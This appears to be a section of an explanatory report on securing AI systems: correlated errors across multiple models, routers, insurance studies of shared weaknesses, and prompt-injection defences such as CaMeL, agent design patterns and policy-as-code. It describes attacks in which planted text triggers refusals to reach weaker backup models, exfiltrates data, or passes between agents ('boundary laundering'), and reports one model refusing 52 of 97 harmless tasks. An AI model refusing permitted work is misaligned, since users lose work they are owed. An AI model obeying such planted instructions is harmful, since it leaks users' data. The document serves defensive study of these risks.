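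Choosing a model from another developer lowered the correlation only slightly. On the easier tests, it was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. If two scanners each missed 10% of malicious files, about 5.8% of those files would get past both scanners at the first correlation and about 5.1% at the second. Errors on exam questions may not follow the same pattern as errors on attacks, but the comparison suggests that choosing a different supplier for the second model helps fairly little by itself.

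Chen then gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the errors shared by each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. The observed rate on programming tasks was 7.9%.

Results for pairs can't establish how often a larger group will fail together, as a small example shows. Two groups of three models each try the same four problems:

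| Problem | Models that fail in the first group | Models that fail in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half of the problems and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independence would predict. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the problems in the first group and on none in the second. A company that plans to use three or more models therefore has to count the cases where all of them fail.

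When every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen's results suggest that choosing among models could still improve on the best single model. On the harder test, the best model answered 85% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. But a system needs to know which model to trust on each question, and Chen found that this was difficult.

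Chen tested four routers, programs that choose which model should answer each request. On the easier tests, a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 percentage points. The most successful router achieved about 9% of that gain, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Two did worse than the best single model. The fourth, itself a language model, sent every request to a single model.

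### How an extra model can make things worse

A second model can make a system less secure, depending on how the system combines the two verdicts. Suppose each scanner misses 10% of malicious files and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones:

| Rule | Malicious files missed (independent errors) | Malicious files missed (correlation 0.5) | Harmless files blocked (independent errors) | Harmless files blocked (correlation 0.5) |
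|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Block a file if either model objects | 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Block a file only if both object | 19% | 14.5% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

A company annoyed by false alarms might block a file only when both scanners flag it. This lets through more malware than one scanner would, because an attacker has to fool only one of the two.

Spreading requests over several models causes a similar problem. If a company splits its requests equally at random among three models and an attack works only on the weakest, each attempt has a one in three chance of reaching that model. An attacker who can try five times will succeed about 87% of the time. The attack would always fail if the company used only one of the two stronger models. If a router instead chooses the model based on the request, an attacker might be able to word a request so that it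 goes to the weakest one.

Chen's results measure accuracy and don't show how often attackers manage this, but they show that a poorly designed router can lose the advantage of having a strong model even when nobody is trying to mislead the router.

Companies often choose a cheaper model as a backup because they expect to use it rarely. But if the system switches to the backup when the main model refuses a request, an attacker can include text that triggers a refusal, so that the backup reads the rest of the file. The GuardBreaker script seemed designed to trigger such a refusal.

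Majority voting avoids giving the weakest model the final decision, but it can fail when an attack transfers from one model to another, as Papernot and colleagues found with image classifiers.

Each model also has its own predictable behaviours. A company that uses two coding assistants has to guard against two sets of invented package names and two sets of passwords that the models tend to generate. If a task requires both models, text that makes either one refuse will stop it. The company also has to retest its defences whenever either supplier updates a model.

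### Shared weaknesses behind separate suppliers

Insurers have a direct interest in whether companies' AI systems fail together. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects an average of ten claims a year. If the customers' losses are independent, more than 30 claims in a year would be extremely rare. If the losses all depend on the same weakness, the average is still ten, but the insurer could receive no claims in most years and 1,000 in one.

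On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study of this problem. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses and that failures could spread across whole industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes the two mechanisms the study identifies.

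Concentration risk comes from common suppliers. Two products from different companies may run on the same model or cloud service, so one interruption can stop both. Correlation risk arises when systems make similar decisions because they rely on similar data or assumptions. This can cause harm while every system is still running, and it can lead two companies with no supplier in common to make the same mistake.

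A second supplier is a good remedy for concentration risk if its product really runs on something else, but a weaker one for correlation risk. The study recommends that companies map the models, data sources and infrastructure behind each of their AI products, and check that important work can continue when a system behaves unexpectedly. The map would show whether two products use the same model, but probably not whether two different models make the same mistakes. A company can find that out only by testing the models on the same cases.

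The researchers interviewed 50 experts between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives and 14 from outside the company. They did not measure how often shared failures happen or what they cost, so the study is evidence of what experienced people in insurance and technology worry about. Measurements come from Kim and colleagues and from Chen, who studied exam questions and résumés rather than business failures or attacks.

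### When a second model is worth its cost

ESET's advice to run further checks when a model gives no answer is consistent with the Zurich and St. Gallen study, because a refusal is a failure that the system can detect. If the first model refuses, a second may finish the analysis. If both refuse, the scanner can still detect that it has no verdict and send the file elsewhere.

A shared mistake is more dangerous because both models report that the file is safe. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this looks the same as successful checking to anyone monitoring the system. It suggests treating unanimous agreement in unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning. That is sensible for a small number of important decisions, but a scanner that treated every agreement as a warning would send most files for review.

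Whether a second model is worth its price depends mainly on what a miss costs. For two models with the same miss rate, the share of malicious files that only the second one catches is

p − P(both miss) = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

In a company that scans 10,000 files a day, of which 20 are malicious, one model with a 10% miss rate lets through two malicious files a day. Adding a second model with the same miss rate, and blocking a file if either model flags it, reduces this to 1.1 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. It also blocks about 98 more harmless files a day if each model wrongly blocks 2% and those errors have the same correlation. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing these additional files takes about 24 hours of staff time a day.

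A second model is worth the cost if a single malicious file could expose a customer database, but not if the first model only sorts support tickets and a mistake would just delay an answer. The company could save money by using the second model only for files that can do the most damage, such as software about to go to customers. Using it only when the first model refuses or gives an uncertain answer would cost even less, but it wouldn't catch malicious files that the first model labels safe with high confidence.

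A check that works differently may also be a better use of the money. Suppose the second check is a conventional tool that misses 20% of malicious files, twice as many as either model. If its misses are independent of the first model's, the two together miss only 2%, compared with 5.5% for the two language models in the example. Even if the independent tool missed half of all malicious files, the combined miss rate would be 5%.

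Gradient Institute recommends human review, fixed rules and models with meaningfully different training for this reason. Ghanem agrees that conventional analysis tools can restore independence, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover. Human reviewers are not automatically independent either, because they may simply accept the model's verdict if they read it before looking at the file. They should therefore reach their own judgement first.

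A company that wants a second model can compare candidates without estimating a correlation by collecting malicious files that got past its first model and counting how many each candidate also misses. In the example, a second model would miss about 10 of every 100 such files if its misses were independent of the first model's, and about 55 if the correlation were 0.5. The company can't see this difference from a candidate's overall score on a public test.

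With 100 files, the measured rate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, so the test can distinguish a good second model from a poor one but not two similar candidates. The test also covers only attacks made before the company added its second model. An attacker who learns that two models check each file can look for a file that gets past both, so the company should have testers try the same thing before it relies on the pair.

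## Designs that keep security decisions outside the model

A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but security still depends on a model's judgement. The alternative is to assume that any model will sometimes give a wrong or manipulated answer, and to build the system so that such an answer can't do serious harm.

In the original example, the bank gave its assistant access to every account and used the system prompt to forbid it from discussing other customers' accounts. The bank could instead rewrite the function that looks up balances so that it takes the customer's identity from the website's login, not from the model, and returns only that customer's accounts. An attacker could still persuade the model to try to reveal a stranger's balance, but the model would have no way to fetch it.

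The bank's rule is the same in both versions. In the first, the model has to follow it, so the protection depends on the model version, the wording of the prompt and the attacker's persistence. In the second, ordinary code enforces the rule. A programmer can read that code, and it works the same way if the model is replaced. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds that an attacker can't persuade the program that checks the rule to ignore it, because that program is not a language model.

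Companies already use this approach when they let agents install packages only from an internal registry, or have an installation program generate passwords. Open WebUI's *LLM Output Unpredictability* describes a similar limit in the company's chat software, where a model acting for a user can't read or do anything the user couldn't.

### What official bodies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of design. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by its technical director for platforms research, David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data together as a single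 sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that an attacker can trick into using it on their behalf. A company should therefore assume that planted text could give an attacker control of every tool the model can use. (A tool is a function, such as sending an email, that software lets a model call.)

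The advice is to constrain a model's tools with ordinary code and limit its access to that of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have only the access the company would give those strangers. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

Six security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. The guidance calls for strict limits on agents' privileges and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tells companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice would rule out an agent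 with access to bank accounts, however well the bank designed its lookup function.

Tests of other defences support this caution. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences that filter text or try to make the model ignore planted instructions. In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks for each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Some newer models resist attacks much better, but a low attack success rate does not limit the damage from an attack that succeeds.

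### Six patterns for building agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so their six patterns all restrict what an agent can do.

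| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a user's message still influences the choice |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
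| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that passes through the program |
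| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, in which the model still reads the message |

For instance, an agent could use map-reduce to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may only answer whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent send them other files.

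### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL is a working system that follows the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the design using the paper's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

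1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, opens the notes.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns the name and address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
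4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The notes could contain an attacker's text, so it marks the address as untrusted.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy lists the address as a trusted one, the document goes out. If not, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the model to email out the company's customer list. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but the program contains no step that fetches the list. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that planted text can change only the value the quarantined model returns.

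A more effective attack would make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's earlier design, from 2023, also separated the two models but did not label values, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy check blocks the document from being sent unless the user approves the address.

The attacker could also change the document's name. If the policy allows Bob to read both documents, CaMeL would send him the wrong one.

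### How many tasks it can still complete

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 tests of whether planted text can divert the agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended system. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

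AgentDojo is well suited to fixed plans, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 longer tasks that all require such a change. In many real tasks, an agent has to follow a helpful instruction it could not have predicted, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL stops planted text from adding a login step to its program, but this also stops the real checkout page from adding one. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of the 60 new tasks than an undefended agent.

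CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. One likely reason is that the planning model has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any of it, and stronger models are better at this.

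### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Narisetty and colleagues object that most evidence for these designs comes from tests against fixed lists of attacks, and that the twelve broken defences also looked secure in such tests. They therefore designed an attack on Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions. A model writes this list and can extend it during a task, so the researchers planted text that presented a harmful action as routine and already authorised.

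Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the specially designed attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent was a small open-weight model and the specially designed attack's gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to act at all. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack with Progent, 27.1% compared with 45.2% without it.

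*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test, using a model to rewrite the planted text repeatedly, guided only by whether each attempt worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rewriting raised the attack success rate against a filter called PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Rewording an attack does little against a system that tracks where each value came from, as long as its policies are correct.

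Attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on these tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. Progent resisted these attacks much better, partly because it often gives the agent read-only permissions for such tasks, which also prevent it from doing most of what is on the list.

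Even a strong model may need this protection. In 949 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no planted text succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. But they warn that attacks designed for the model might have worked, because large contests using such attacks have found successful ones against every leading model tested. The model's resistance could also change with the next update.

### When one agent instructs another

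CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents share the work, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, demonstrated this with a system in which one agent assigned the work, another read a database and a third sent messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

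The first two agents kept to their plans, and neither planning model received the planted text. But the agent assigning the work put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. The third agent's planning model therefore received the planted text as part of the request and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if agents can include what they have read in their instructions to each other, some request will always make boundary laundering possible.

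Their solution resembles the one for SQL injection in that agents send instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels. The tests used no security policies, so they measured the effect of fixing the plan but not of checking where data may go.

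### Model judgements as authorisation

Some developers take the opposite approach and let a model decide whether an action may go ahead. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied applications built on System One models, which answer set questions with a choice, a score or a probability instead of free text. An application might ask how likely a command is to be safe, and run it if the probability is high enough. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first public model of this kind, on 15 September 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google released their own within two months.

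The researchers searched GitHub for code that used these models and found 523 applications by 26 November. They collected reports of security flaws from GitHub's advisory database and the applications' own issue pages. They kept the 1,359 reports that involved the model and affected code already merged or released. They then judged how badly each flaw could damage confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the system running).

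The researchers rated 276 flaws High for at least one of the three, including 116 rated High for all three. They drew particular attention to incomplete policy enforcement, in which an application acts without making every check its rules require. This was one of the three most common types, with 172 cases, 44 of them rated High. The researchers conclude that treating a model's judgement as sufficient authorisation carries severe risks.

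The principle is sound because a model can correctly judge a command harmless even when the person who sent it doesn't have permission to run it. At the bank, two people could ask for the same account balance in the same words when only one of them owns the account.

The figures support this conclusion less directly. The researchers counted the 116 across all 1,359 flaws, not just among cases where an application trusted a model too much. Incomplete policy enforcement was only somewhat more serious than the other types, with 26% of cases rated High compared with 20% of the rest. When the researchers sorted the flaws by cause, they attributed just four to relying on a model's judgement alone, compared with 89 to incomplete or inconsistent checks in ordinary code, 84 to code that left out or misapplied a required decision, and 77 to applications that carried on after the model failed to give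 a valid answer.

The study also can't show how common these flaws are, because it includes only reported flaws and gives the same number, 523, for the applications it identified and the applications the flaws came from.

### When the rules are wrong

Many of the flaws in the System One study came from the code that was supposed to control the model. An application called Bouncer approved certain commands beginning with `ls`, which lists files, without consulting the model. Its check overlooked a symbol that writes the list into another file, so a command could overwrite the key that let the computer's owner log in remotely.

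In a home automation application, Jev correctly chose the option for locking the front door, but the code translated that choice into a command to unlock it. Another application failed open when the model's supplier rejected its request, showing a warning but still approving the deletion of a file.

A more accurate model would not have prevented any of these errors. They were at least repeatable, so a programmer could find the faulty line of code, fix it and test the fix.

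Checking what a command does can also be safer than checking how it looks. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that runs each of an agent's actions in an isolated sandbox and observes its effects before allowing it. Developers write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so they can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after an agent has read a sensitive file. *Tether* reports that the system blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked fewer than 5% of harmless actions. A system like this could have caught Bouncer's mistake if the policy had protected the login key, but a proof can't show that the developers chose the right files to protect.

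Labels can also be wrong. Most of these designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that this fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting text from a malicious page.

### Decisions that rules cannot express

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text. For example, a user might ask an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. No simple rule can recognise every meeting request, so a model has to decide, and the email's author can influence that decision.

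CaMeL and similar systems can ask the user to approve an action, but people who receive too many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Willison also worries that ordinary users would have to think about security policies, which even experienced engineers find difficult.

A compromise is to let the model make decisions within limits that code enforces. The assistant could add events to the calendar but not delete any or invite outsiders, so a malicious email could at worst create a false appointment. For riskier actions, the code could require approval from both fixed rules and a model. A mistaken approval by the model would then do no harm by itself, though an attacker could still stop legitimate work by making the model refuse.

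Developers sometimes reject stricter rules because they would disrupt normal use. In the System One study, developers began work on 1,089 of the flaws, but 198 remained exploitable afterwards, including 90 in applications that used the model as a security control. One such application checked a script before approving it but could not stop somebody from replacing the script before it ran. Its developer declined to require human approval each time, because users ran large numbers of scripts unattended and the rule "would block the fleet rather than protect it".

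### Harms these designs leave open

Rules that restrict a model's use of tools can't stop it from giving a false answer. If text planted in a document makes the bank's assistant misstate a fee or misrepresent a contract, the assistant has not exceeded its permissions. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from its goals. Open WebUI likewise doesn't count harmful output as a vulnerability unless it leads to a flaw in the software's own code or controls.

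This is a serious gap for systems whose main output is an answer. A malware scanner may have no tools, but a user may still install a malicious file because the scanner labels it safe. The company can limit the damage by restricting what the file can do once it runs, but code around the model can't make the verdict correct.

Information can also leak through permitted actions. Suppose an agent's program requests a harmless image from a website once for each unpaid bill. The site's owner can count the requests to learn the number of unpaid bills, even though the agent never sends it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two such side channels in their own system. Blocking them requires more complicated software, which is harder to verify.

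These designs also cannot ensure that a model completes its task. If planted text makes CaMeL's quarantined model refuse, the interpreter keeps the data safe, but the task may go unfinished. Models can also refuse when there is no attack. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that it associated the benchmark with prompt injection attacks.
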